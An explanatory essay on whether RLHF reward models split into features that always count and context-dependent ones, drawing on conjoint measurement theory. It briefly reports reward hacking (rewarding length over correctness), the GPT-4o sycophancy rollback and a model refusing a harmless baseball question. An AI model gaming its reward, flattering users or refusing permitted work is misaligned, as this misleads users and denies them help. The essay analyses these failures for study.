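# Whether Reward Models Can Be Split into Features That Always Count and Features That Count Only in Context

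## Reward models and what it would mean to split one

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how well the response answers the prompt. It learns to do this from judgements that people or AI systems have made about pairs of responses. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

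The score is a single number, but the judgements behind it depend on many properties of a response, such as whether it is correct, how long it is and how it addresses the reader. Some of these properties plausibly help on every prompt, while others help on some prompts and hurt on others. The question is whether the score can be split into one part for each kind of property.

### From comparisons to a score

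The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the task's own reward. Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds a pair. A neural network learned to assign rewards that agreed with the picks, and the agent was trained to maximize those rewards.

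OpenAI applied the recipe to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers replaced a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so any formula linking scores to choices has to allow for disagreement.

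The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength p, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, and divide top and bottom by e^r₁. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x this gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

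The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, in which case the correction is also larger.

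The language model then trains against the finished score. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have drifted from where they started, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how much the training recipe has grown since InstructGPT. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, much of it against answers that a program can check. Preference-trained reward models are still used, for instance in the last stage of DeepSeek's R1 recipe, where they help refine the model on general requests.

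### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If we add to any reward r(x, y) a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt, both rewards in a pair shift by the same amount. Every gap and every predicted choice stays the same, so we cannot distinguish r from r + f using data of this kind.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). It proves that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same trained language model. The second result holds because, under the penalised objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies this product by the same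 factor, e^(f(x)/β), for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Practitioners handle this by setting the zero point by hand. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, and Christiano and colleagues normalised theirs for the same reason. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a raw score carries no information by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, recommends testing a reward model on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour rather than reading its score as an absolute measure of value.

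### Two prompts and two features

A small example makes the rest concrete. Prompt A asks: "Is 91 prime? Answer yes or no." Prompt B asks for a lesson on how to test whether a number is prime. A feature is a measurable property of a response, judged alone or against its prompt, and the example has two of them. Correctness is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. Length is 0 for a line or so and 1 for several paragraphs. The reward is

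r = 3 × correctness + w × length, with w = −1 under prompt A and w = +2 under prompt B.

Each multiplier is a feature's weight, which is how much the reward changes when the feature rises by one unit. Correctness has weight 3 under both prompts, but the weight of length depends on the context, which is whatever the judgement is conditioned on besides the response (here just the prompt).

| Response | Correctness | Length | Reward under A | Reward under B |
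|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Long and correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Under A, the short correct answer ("No") scores 1 point higher than the long correct one, so raters choose it 73% of the time. Under B, the long correct answer scores 2 points higher than the short one, so raters choose it 88% of the time. Of the two long answers, the correct one scores 3 points higher under either prompt.

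The short correct answer scores 3 in both columns, but this match has no meaning. Adding 10 to every score under A would change the column to 13, 12, 9 and leave every prediction the same. The zero point of length is also arbitrary. If a short answer counted as length 1 and a long one as length 2, every score under A would drop by 1 and every score under B would rise by 2, but the differences within each column would stay the same.

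Comparisons can still measure a feature's weight, because the weight is a difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The weight of length under A, for example, is the reward of the long correct answer minus that of the short correct answer, 2 − 3 = −1. We can therefore use these data to study how a feature's weight changes from prompt to prompt, but not whether responses to A are better on the whole than responses to B.

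The example also assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which infers the size of a reward gap from how often raters agree. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that this formula isn't necessary because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished responses. For that purpose e^r works as well as r, and using e^r turns the example's sum into a product in which the effect of correctness depends on length. But training under the drift penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps, as the e^(r/β) factor shows, so there the sum and the product are different rewards.

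### Why anyone wants a split

The simplest reason to split a reward model is to see what it rewards before training a language model against it. The score is usually a weighted sum of the last internal layer's activations, so writing those activations as a sum of parts also writes the score as a sum of parts. *IR$^3$* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and lists how much each feature adds to the score in what it calls a scorecard. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for the same kind of inspection, proposes a test of whether a small set of such features accounts for most of the reward.

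*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post, gives such a scorecard for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Switching off the feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Responses scored higher when they told the user that the user was right and the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant's answer had been correct. Web addresses lowered the score. Switching off the relevant features often did not remove the whole difference in reward, so the list of features was incomplete.

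A commenter on the post counted web addresses in the training data and found 940 pairs with a link only in the rejected response and 199 with one only in the preferred response. A rule that always counts links against a response would get about one in six of these pairs wrong. The counts don't show whether the link itself swayed the raters in those 199 pairs, and a rule without access to context could not be used to determine this either. Even if a scorecard gives an internal feature a fixed weight, the readable property behind that feature may not count the same everywhere, because every internal feature is computed from the prompt and response together.

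A second reason to split a reward model is to carry part of the reward to new tasks. If correctness has the same weight on every prompt, a model can learn that weight from arithmetic questions and apply it to chemistry. Length does not transfer this way because its weight depends on the prompt. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and learns from equal numbers of A and B pairs, each comparing a short correct answer with a long correct one. Raters choose the long answer 27% of the time under A and 88% under B, or 57% on average. The best single weight on length is about +0.3, which is too low for B and has the wrong sign for A.

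In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a strong public reward model to score pairs of responses after replacing their prompts with unrelated ones from the same data. The gaps between the paired rewards stayed centred near their original values. The researchers' explanation is that two different prompts rarely come with the same pair of responses, so a model can lower its training loss by widening these gaps without using the prompt. They propose separating out the part of the reward that depends on the response alone.

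The third reason is safety in a mundane sense, because training exploits whatever the score rewards too much. Length is the classic example. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), from the developers of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, reports that raters tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers and that a reward model can come to over-emphasise such traits at the expense of content. The running example has the same flaw. Under B, a wrong lesson of length 2 scores 4, while the short correct answer scores 3. A language model that finds it easier to write longer answers than correct ones will therefore write longer answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) says that relying on superficial features in this way causes systematic bias and reward hacking, the practice of raising the score without doing the task better.

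Two incidents at OpenAI show this in deployed products. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which together with other changes had weakened the main signal. This is the company's own early assessment.

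In the other incident, which is closer to the present subject, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI had applied the signal only when that personality was switched on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. So a split that correctly marked a feature as good in only one context would have shown OpenAI what to look for, but would not by itself have confined the habit to that context.

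### The question, stated precisely

A reward can always be written as a shared part plus a context part. In the example, the length weights of −1 for A and +2 for B are an average of 0.5 plus deviations of −1.5 and +1.5. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does this with users in place of prompts, writing each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation. Because weights may be negative, one user can reward what another penalises.

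On artificial data with opposed tastes built in, their method recovered the personal part. On two real datasets, the personal part did not help. On one of them, Community Alignment, the shared part alone predicted held-out choices about 3 points better than the original reward model, and deleting every personal term changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. They acknowledge that the real data may still contain weaker personal tastes, or tastes the method cannot represent. One can always write down a context part, but it may predict nothing.

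So the question needs conditions. Fix a list of features in advance, since otherwise one could define a feature such as "as long as this prompt calls for" and the difficulty would vanish into the definition. Then ask whether the features divide into two groups, a and b, so that

r(x, y) = f(x) + S(a) + C(x, b)

Here f(x) depends only on the prompt, and comparisons cannot detect it. S is the part that always counts. It depends on the prompt only through the features themselves, and raising any feature in a never lowers it. C is the part in which the prompt may change how much a feature counts, or whether it counts for or against the response.

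In the running example, a is correctness, b is length, S is 3 × correctness and C is w × length. This reward splits because someone wrote it as a sum of those two terms. A reward model trained on real judgements doesn't come with its features sorted into a and b, and it may not split at all, for two reasons. First, there may be no feature that belongs in a for every prompt, including prompts that nobody thought to collect. Second, the features may not add. In the example, a long wrong lesson on primes gets 2 points and a short wrong one gets 0, but a real rater might well think the long one worse, since it teaches the mistake more thoroughly. In that case the effect of length depends on correctness as well as on the prompt, and no sum of this form will reproduce the rater's choices.

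## Features that always count, sometimes count, or reverse

To sort features into the two groups we need a more careful definition of a weight. In the running example the weight of length depended only on the prompt, but in general it can also depend on the rest of the response. Suppose we describe a response by its features φ₁, …, φₙ and write the reward as r(x, φ). The weight of feature i is then

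wᵢ(x, φ) = r(x, φ with φᵢ one unit higher) − r(x, φ)

with the other features held fixed.

### How a weight can change with the context

A feature is monotone if wᵢ(x, φ) ≥ 0 for every context x and all feature values φ, and strictly monotone if the weight is always above zero. In the running example, correctness is strictly monotone because its weight is always 3. The definition also covers faults. For example, if typos always count against a response, then freedom from typos is a monotone feature.

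Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) use an equivalent condition in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*. They call a reward monotone if it never falls when every feature rises or stays the same. The two definitions agree because raising several features at once amounts to raising them one after another. In their model, a designer uses different prompts to give copies of a language model different reward functions, all monotone in the same features. A feature may therefore count heavily under one prompt and not at all under another, but it can never count against a response.

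A weight of zero in some contexts is compatible with monotonicity, though not with strict monotonicity. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove makes no difference when the stove is off, but matters more and more as it heats up.

An outweighed feature can easily look like one with zero weight. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features drove a choice, treat the rest as irrelevant, and create extra training pairs by swapping the values of the irrelevant features. Suppose a rater facing prompt A picks a short correct answer (reward 3) over a long wrong one (−1) and mentions only correctness. Swapping the lengths gives a long correct answer (2) and a short wrong one (0). The rater would still pick the correct answer, so the new pair's label is right, but only because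 correctness outweighs length, which still has a weight of −1 here.

A salience change occurs when context alters the size of a weight but not its sign, so wᵢ(x) and wᵢ(x′) differ but are both positive or both negative. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured several such changes in people's ratings. They analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated on a scale from 1 to 100. A response one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher on average. This bonus was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations on a topic of the person's choosing.

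A salience change can reverse a choice between two responses even when the feature counts in favour of a response under both prompts. Under prompt B, a wrong lesson of length 2 beats the short correct answer by 4 points to 3. If the prompt instead asks for a brief explanation of why 91 is not prime, and length has a weight of +0.5, the wrong answer of length 2 scores 1 and loses.

A sign reversal is a stronger claim, that wᵢ(x) > 0 and wᵢ(x′) < 0, as with the length weights of +2 under B and −1 under A. Showing a reversal requires comparing responses that differ only in that feature, or adjusting for the other differences. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that context usually changes the salience of features without changing the underlying preference. A feature whose sign never reverses can stay in the group that always counts, with a weight that varies.

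### Weights that depend on the response

Sometimes a weight changes sign within a single context. More explanation improves a lesson on primality up to a point, after which further explanation is padding. Suppose that under prompt B the reward for length L is 2.5L − 0.5L² instead of 2L. The first unit of length still adds 2 points, the second adds 1, the third adds nothing, and the fourth subtracts 1. Replacing length with two features, useful detail and padding, could avoid the sign change, but a grader would need the prompt to tell them apart.

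In an interaction, the weight of one feature depends on the value of another. The long wrong lesson that teaches its mistake thoroughly is a case of this. We can model it under prompt B as

r = 3 × correctness + (3 × correctness − 1) × length

Length still has a weight of +2 in a correct response, but its weight is −1 in a wrong one, so length isn't monotone. The long wrong lesson now scores −1 and the short wrong one 0. The weight of correctness also varies, from 3 in a short response to 6 in a long one, but it is always positive, so correctness is still monotone.

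Both features in an interaction can be monotone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5 on safety-related prompts. One model scores helpfulness h and another scores safety s, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. Raising h by a small amount raises the reward by s times that amount, which is never negative, and the same holds for raising s. But helpfulness adds nothing to the reward when safety is 0, so its weight depends on safety and the reward is not a sum of two separate parts. A reward can therefore be monotone in its features without being additive, and the reverse is also possible.

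Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues concede that a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. If asked which ball has the better size, that person would give an answer that doesn't explain the preference.

### What an average weight hides

Researchers usually estimate a feature's weight by averaging over many prompts. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that one attribute changes, such as sentiment, and measures the average change in reward. Rewriting also introduces unintended changes, such as fixing typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites each rewrite to restore the original attribute, then compares the two versions. Both have had their typos fixed, so the effect of that change cancels out if it doesn't interact with the attribute under study.

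Suppose this method measured the running example without error, and let a share p of the prompts be of type B. The average weight of length would be

2p − 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The average is 1.4 with 80% B prompts and 0.5 with equal shares, and it is positive whenever B prompts make up more than a third of the total. Length still lowers the score of a response to A by one point in every mixture. A reward model that ignored the prompt and learned from the 80% mixture would therefore reward padding in yes-or-no answers.

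The average also depends on which responses you start from. Suppose there are equal numbers of A and B prompts, and 90% of the responses to B are long but only 10% of those to A. Then 90% of the long responses belong to B, so the average weight of length among them is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. Among the short responses, which mostly belong to A, it is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. Reber and colleagues define these two averages separately and warn that they can differ substantially. Here they have opposite signs, even though the reward function is the same.

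A negative average weight shows that a feature isn't monotone, because at least one of the weights in the average must be negative. A positive average doesn't prove that the feature is monotone, because some of the weights may still be negative.

In real reward models, the link between length and reward can be loose. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on building synthetic training data, examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. Longer responses tended to score higher (correlation 0.31), but the longest of the five scored highest on only 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. This doesn't show that the effect of length reversed, since the longest response may have lost for other reasons, such as a mistake.

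Better evidence comes from how much the weight varies. Chen and colleagues estimate that length has an average weight of 0.23, in units of each person's spread of ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people and another 0.17 between conversations. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the combined standard deviation is 0.24, and length would count against a response in about one conversation in six. Chen and colleagues don't report the one-in-six figure, and it depends on their statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions estimated the variation between people too imprecisely to confirm it.

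Plotting the weight for each prompt is more informative than averaging. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) does this for language models choosing between names, cities or numbers. For each wording of the question, it records how often the model prefers the item with a given feature. A wide spread means some wordings favour the feature and others favour its absence. Chance produces some of the spread, since each wording's figure comes from only 400 trials, but the study concludes that wording does switch preferences on and off.

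### Needing the prompt and depending on the prompt

Whether a grader needs the prompt to measure a feature is a separate question from whether the feature's weight keeps the same sign across prompts, though people often confuse the two. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Weight keeps its sign | Weight changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| A grader needs only the response | Contains bomb-making instructions (always against) | Length |
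| A grader needs the prompt too | Answers the question asked | Repeats the prompt's wording |

Anyone can count the words in a response without seeing the prompt, but the count doesn't show whether more words would help. A grader does need the prompt to judge whether a response answers the question asked, because "No" answers prompt A but not "What is 91 divided by 7?" Reber and colleagues make a similar point about helpfulness, since a recipe may help with a question about cooking but not with one about history. Once a grader has seen the question, answering it seems to count in a response's favour everywhere. A grader also needs the prompt to tell whether a response repeats the prompt's wording, but this feature can count for or against the response. It helps in proofreading, where most of the user's sentences should stay, and hurts when a student asks for an explanation in other words.

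The entry for "answers the question asked" holds only for requests that the developer wants answered. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts at OpenAI into three types: those to comply with, those to refuse briefly, and sensitive ones, such as requests about self-harm, to decline with care. A language model estimates how likely each statement in a list is to be true of the response, for example that it contains a short apology, and a weighted sum of these estimates supplies the safety part of the reward. The rules label a complete and accurate answer as desired for the first type and unacceptable for the second. "Follows logically from the conversation" is a safer entry for that cell, because the rules penalise an illogical reply under all three types.

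The top left cell is the hardest to fill because a user can usually ask for less of any property we can measure from the response alone. A teacher might want a paragraph full of spelling mistakes for a proofreading exercise, or a sentence that breaks off halfway. The request doesn't have to name the property. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, takes several responses to one question and has a language model write a new prompt for each response that makes it the preferred one. The language model must not use style words such as "formal" or "concise" in these prompts.

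The features that always count are those a developer won't let the user override. Of the 21 statements in the rules of Mu and colleagues, only four carry the same label under all three types of prompt, and all four describe faults: unsafe content, illogical replies, appeals to a safety policy, and claims to have human feelings or experiences. Even treating claims of feelings as a fault is a choice about a particular product, since a user writing a play could reasonably ask for a character who has feelings.

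Separating out the part of the reward that depends only on the response, as Mao and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't isolate the features that always count. That part can include a length bonus, which would also apply to prompt A.

### Hard cases

Whether correctness is monotone depends on how we define it. Suppose a teacher wants three wrong answers to 7 × 13 for a multiple-choice quiz. If correctness means true arithmetic, offering 91 counts against the response, so the feature has reversed. If it means doing accurately what the prompt asks, 92 is a correct response and the weight can stay at 3. The second definition keeps the feature monotone by including more of the context. This is fair because a grader can check whether 92 is a wrong answer without knowing which response people prefer. A length feature defined as "as long as this prompt calls for" would fail that test, because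 a grader would first have to find out what length people want.

Refusal is easier to classify, since a grader can usually recognise one without the prompt. It reverses, because much the same refusal can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. Mu and colleagues report that a model trained on human safety labels declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball with much the same sentence it used for a request for malicious code. Their rules also require brief refusals to state that the model can't comply. In Chen and colleagues' data, refusal language and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points on average, and the penalty was smaller on controversial topics, which on its own would suggest a change in salience.

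Expressed confidence seems to count for little on average. Phrases of caution changed ratings by only 0.05 points in Chen and colleagues' analysis, but their weight rose with the length of the prompt, so the average probably hides some variation. A developer wants an interaction, in which confidence counts for a correct answer and against a wrong one, but raters who can't check the answer will struggle to judge it that way. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found people overestimate how factual assertive responses are. A reward model trained on such judgements may reward confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

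*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found polite phrases almost equally often in preferred and rejected responses. This could mean that raters ignore politeness, or that they like it in some contexts and dislike it in others. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that raters are indifferent to one kind of politeness, phrases that praise or validate the user. These phrases had an average weight of 0.09 points, and the estimated variation between people and between conversations was also close to zero. By contrast, Mu and colleagues require a short apology in a brief refusal, so a sentence of apology helps there but a paragraph hurts.

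Humour can help or hurt the same response, since a few jokes improve a wedding speech but thirty make it worse. Its effect can also reverse between prompts, because a joke that suits a wedding speech would spoil a letter of condolence.

Whether a citation helps may depend on context outside the prompt. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help a user in another country, and the prompt may not reveal where the user lives. The rules therefore favour replies about self-harm that contain no links or other resources. A citation's value also depends on its accuracy, since a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is worse than no reference.

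Correct instructions for a harmful act are the clearest challenge to the idea that correctness always counts, because working instructions for a bomb are worse than faulty ones. OpenAI's researchers have dealt with this in two ways. Mu and colleagues reverse the sign of correctness between types of prompt. Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness, h, by safety, s. If a response is clearly unsafe, s is 0, so the reward is 0 whether or not the instructions work. But s can also take values between 0 and 1, and their policy takes into account how far a response would lower the barrier to harm. Suppose a working recipe gets h = 1 and s = 0, and a badly flawed one gets h = 0.5 and s = 0.2. The flawed recipe gets a reward of 0.1 and the working one gets 0, so correctness lowers the reward.

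A refusal that offers safe alternatives would score higher than both, because the helpfulness score also rewards constructive refusals. With h = 0.6 and s = 1, it would score 0.6. In this design, the reward is monotone in helpfulness and safety but not in correctness or refusal. The reversals happen within the helpfulness and safety scores, which graders assign based on both the prompt and the response.

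## When a preference order allows a monotone split

If raters always choose a correct response over a wrong one that is otherwise the same, then correctness counts everywhere. We can tell this from their choices without knowing how large its weight is. Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have studied which patterns of choice fit a score that rises with every feature, and which fit a sum with one term per feature. This field is called conjoint measurement. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, surveys it for people choosing between options with several attributes, such as offices that differ in rent, size and commute.

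### From an order to a score

The theory starts from a relation between responses, "at least as good as". A score can match this relation only if the relation is complete, meaning that people can compare any two responses, and transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For a finite or countably infinite set of responses, these two conditions are also enough. The score is fixed only up to an increasing transformation, so r, 2r and e^r all represent the same order.

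Transitivity can fail even when every feature counts in every context. Suppose raters grade accuracy, clarity and detail from 1 to 3 and choose the response with the higher grade on more of the three. Response X has grades 3, 2, 1, response Y has 2, 1, 3, and response Z has 1, 3, 2. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Raising a response's grade never makes it lose a comparison it would otherwise win, but no score can reproduce these choices. If each comparison appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. The discussion below assumes that the choices form a complete and transitive order.

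### Independence

A feature is independent if people rank its values the same way, including any ties, whatever the other features are. Bouyssou and Pirlot call an order weakly independent if each individual feature is independent.

The central result appears in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, and Bouyssou and Pirlot restate it. A preference relation on a finite or countably infinite set is complete, transitive and weakly independent if and only if we can represent it by a score of the form

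g(v₁(φ₁), …, vₙ(φₙ))

where each vᵢ turns the values of one feature into numbers and g increases in every one of its arguments. For larger sets the order must also meet a technical condition that guarantees it has a numerical score at all.

One direction of the proof starts with any score V that matches the order. Independence gives each feature a single ranking of its values, so let vᵢ number the values of feature i by that ranking, with tied values sharing a number. We define g(v₁, v₂, …) as the score V of any response whose features have those numbers. Swapping a value for a tied one doesn't change V, so g is well defined. Swapping it for a better one raises V whatever the other features are, so g is increasing.

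The score in this theorem increases in vᵢ, but vᵢ need not increase in the feature itself. For example, if we add 3 points for correctness to the reward for lessons under prompt B in which length L earns 2.5L − 0.5L², lengths 2 and 3 tie for best and lengths 1 and 4 tie behind them, whether or not the lesson is correct. Length is therefore independent, although more of it eventually lowers the reward. A monotone feature must have the same ranking everywhere, and that ranking must run from low values to high ones.

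The theorem also excludes features that sometimes stop mattering. People who judged by OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety would prefer more helpfulness when safety is above 0 but be indifferent to it when safety is 0, so helpfulness violates independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a weaker condition, weak separability, which forbids only strict preferences that reverse between settings. Together with completeness and transitivity, it is equivalent to the existence of a score that never falls as any vᵢ rises. Independence therefore corresponds to strictly monotone features and weak separability to monotone ones, provided the ranking runs upwards.

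### Why a sum needs more

A sum of one term per feature requires independence for groups of features as well as for single ones. Suppose raters score correct lessons on primality by whether they contain a worked example, whether they contain a proof, and whether their wording is plain:

| | Neither | Example only | Proof only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical wording | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain wording | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

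Each of the three features always raises the score, but a proof is better than an example when the wording is technical and worse when it is plain. Preferences like these are weakly independent but have no additive score. In a sum, the term for wording would be the same on both sides of each comparison and would cancel, so the choice between example and proof could not depend on the wording.

Even independence for every group isn't enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an order over nine options with two attributes that passes every test of independence but fits no sum. Here it is with labels from the lesson example, where 9 marks the best lesson and 1 the worst:

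| | Clear | Fairly clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| One example | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| No examples | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The ranks fall along every row and down every column, so both features always count. But the score can't be a sum of separate scores for clarity and examples. A fairly clear lesson with no examples (3) beats an unclear one with one example (2), so in a sum, going from unclear to fairly clear would add more than the first example. A clear lesson with one example (8) beats a fairly clear one with two (7), so going from fairly clear to clear would add more than the second example. Going from unclear to clear would then add more than both examples together, and a clear lesson with no examples would beat an unclear one with two. In fact, the unclear lesson with two examples (6) beats the clear lesson with none (4).

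Double cancellation is the condition that rules this out. Let a, b and c be values of one feature and p, q and r values of the other. If (a, q) is at least as good as (b, p), and (b, r) is at least as good as (c, q), then (a, r) must be at least as good as (c, p). To see why a sum requires it, write the first two comparisons as inequalities and add them:

v(a) + w(q) ≥ v(b) + w(p)
v(b) + w(r) ≥ v(c) + w(q)

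The terms v(b) and w(q) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves v(a) + w(r) ≥ v(c) + w(p).

Double cancellation comes from the work that founded the field. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits additive conjoint measurement to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, a discussion paper that came out in print a year later, Debreu (1959) treated the two features as the axes of a plane. Vertical and horizontal lines each hold one feature fixed, and a third family of curves joins responses that people like equally. A sum of the two features' contributions can represent these preferences if we can stretch the axes until all three families consist of parallel straight lines. Debreu took his characterisation of such families from a theorem by the geometer Thomsen.

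Luce and Tukey's method builds the numbers step by step, much as one measures a rod by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. Starting with an unclear lesson that has no examples, we find how much clearer it must become for raters to like it exactly as much as an unclear lesson with one example. That gain in clarity is one unit. From the new level of clarity, the next gain that raters like exactly as much as adding one example is the second unit. We can then use a unit of clarity to mark off the scale for examples in the same way. The result is a grid of lessons with a number for each.

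The numbers predict choices across the whole grid only if the order meets Thomsen's condition, a version of double cancellation for ties. The full theorem for two features, as Bouyssou and Pirlot state it, assumes that each feature matters somewhere. It also assumes that if one value of a feature makes a response too good to tie with another response and a second value makes it too bad, some value in between makes it tie exactly. Given these assumptions, a sum represents the order if and only if the order is complete, transitive and independent, meets Thomsen's condition, and contains no difference so large that repeated small steps can never reach it. With three or more features that matter, independence for groups of features is strong enough to replace Thomsen's condition. Debreu's version assumes instead that features vary continuously. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach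 to Additive Representations*, Wakker (1988) generalised Debreu's theorem but argued that the step-by-step approach is preferable.

Features of responses often don't vary smoothly enough for exact ties. Correctness in the running example has only two values. For finite sets, Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no fixed list of conditions like double cancellation can determine in every case whether a split exists, because one can always construct an order that passes the first conditions on the list and fails a later one. For any particular set, a computer can write each recorded choice as an inequality between sums of unknown values, then use linear programming to find values that satisfy all the inequalities or show that there are none. If there are none, one can look for the values that violate the fewest inequalities. Data from human raters will nearly always need this step, because raters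 disagree.

A sum can rank responses in the same order as a reward that isn't a sum. If helpfulness h and safety s are both above 0, then log(h × s) = log h + log s, so OpenAI's product h × s ranks responses exactly as the sum log h + log s does. The sizes of the reward gaps differ, as they do between r and e^r.

### When one factor sets the ranking of another

Independence fails when people rank a feature's values differently in different settings. One orderly kind of failure is what measurement theorists call sign dependence, in which each setting of a second feature preserves the ranking of the first feature's values, reverses it, or makes all the values equal. Suppose a response states a claim with confidence c between 0 and 1, and the reward is c if the claim is true and −c if it is false. Raters prefer more confidence in true claims and less in false ones, so the sign of confidence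 depends on truth. Truth itself is monotone, because a true claim is never worse than a false one stated with the same confidence. The reward is a simple product of confidence and truth (coded as 1 or −1), and Tversky's (1967) *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of choices to fit any specified polynomial of this kind.

Length in the running example is also sign-dependent, this time on the prompt, because lengths rank from short to long under prompt A and from long to short under prompt B. Many real prompts would not fit this pattern. If a prompt asks for one paragraph, for example, a paragraph ranks above both a single line and a full page, so the ranking matches neither B's ranking nor its reverse.

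In a conditional preference network, the ranking of one factor's values can change in any way depending on the values of other factors. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) proposed these networks as a compact way to record which preferences depend on which others, all else being equal. Each factor is a node in a diagram, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first factor's value affects how a person ranks the second's values. Each node has a table with one ranking for every combination of values at the nodes that point to it.

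Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate a failure of independence with gourmets who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Their example can be drawn as a network with two nodes, one for the main course and one for the wine. Suppose the gourmets prefer beef to fish whatever the wine. The main-course node has the ranking "beef over fish" and an arrow to the wine node, which has the table "with beef, red over white; with fish, white over red". Comparing meals that differ in only one item is then enough to rank all four. From best to worst, they are beef with red, beef with white, fish with white, and fish with red.

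The running example also fits such a network, with an arrow from the prompt to length and none to correctness. But the network records only rankings, not amounts. Under prompt A, it ranks correct above wrong and short above long, and doesn't determine whether a long correct answer beats a short wrong one. With the weight of −1 on length, the long correct answer wins by 2 points to 0. If the weight were −4, it would lose by −1 to 0, but the network would be the same.

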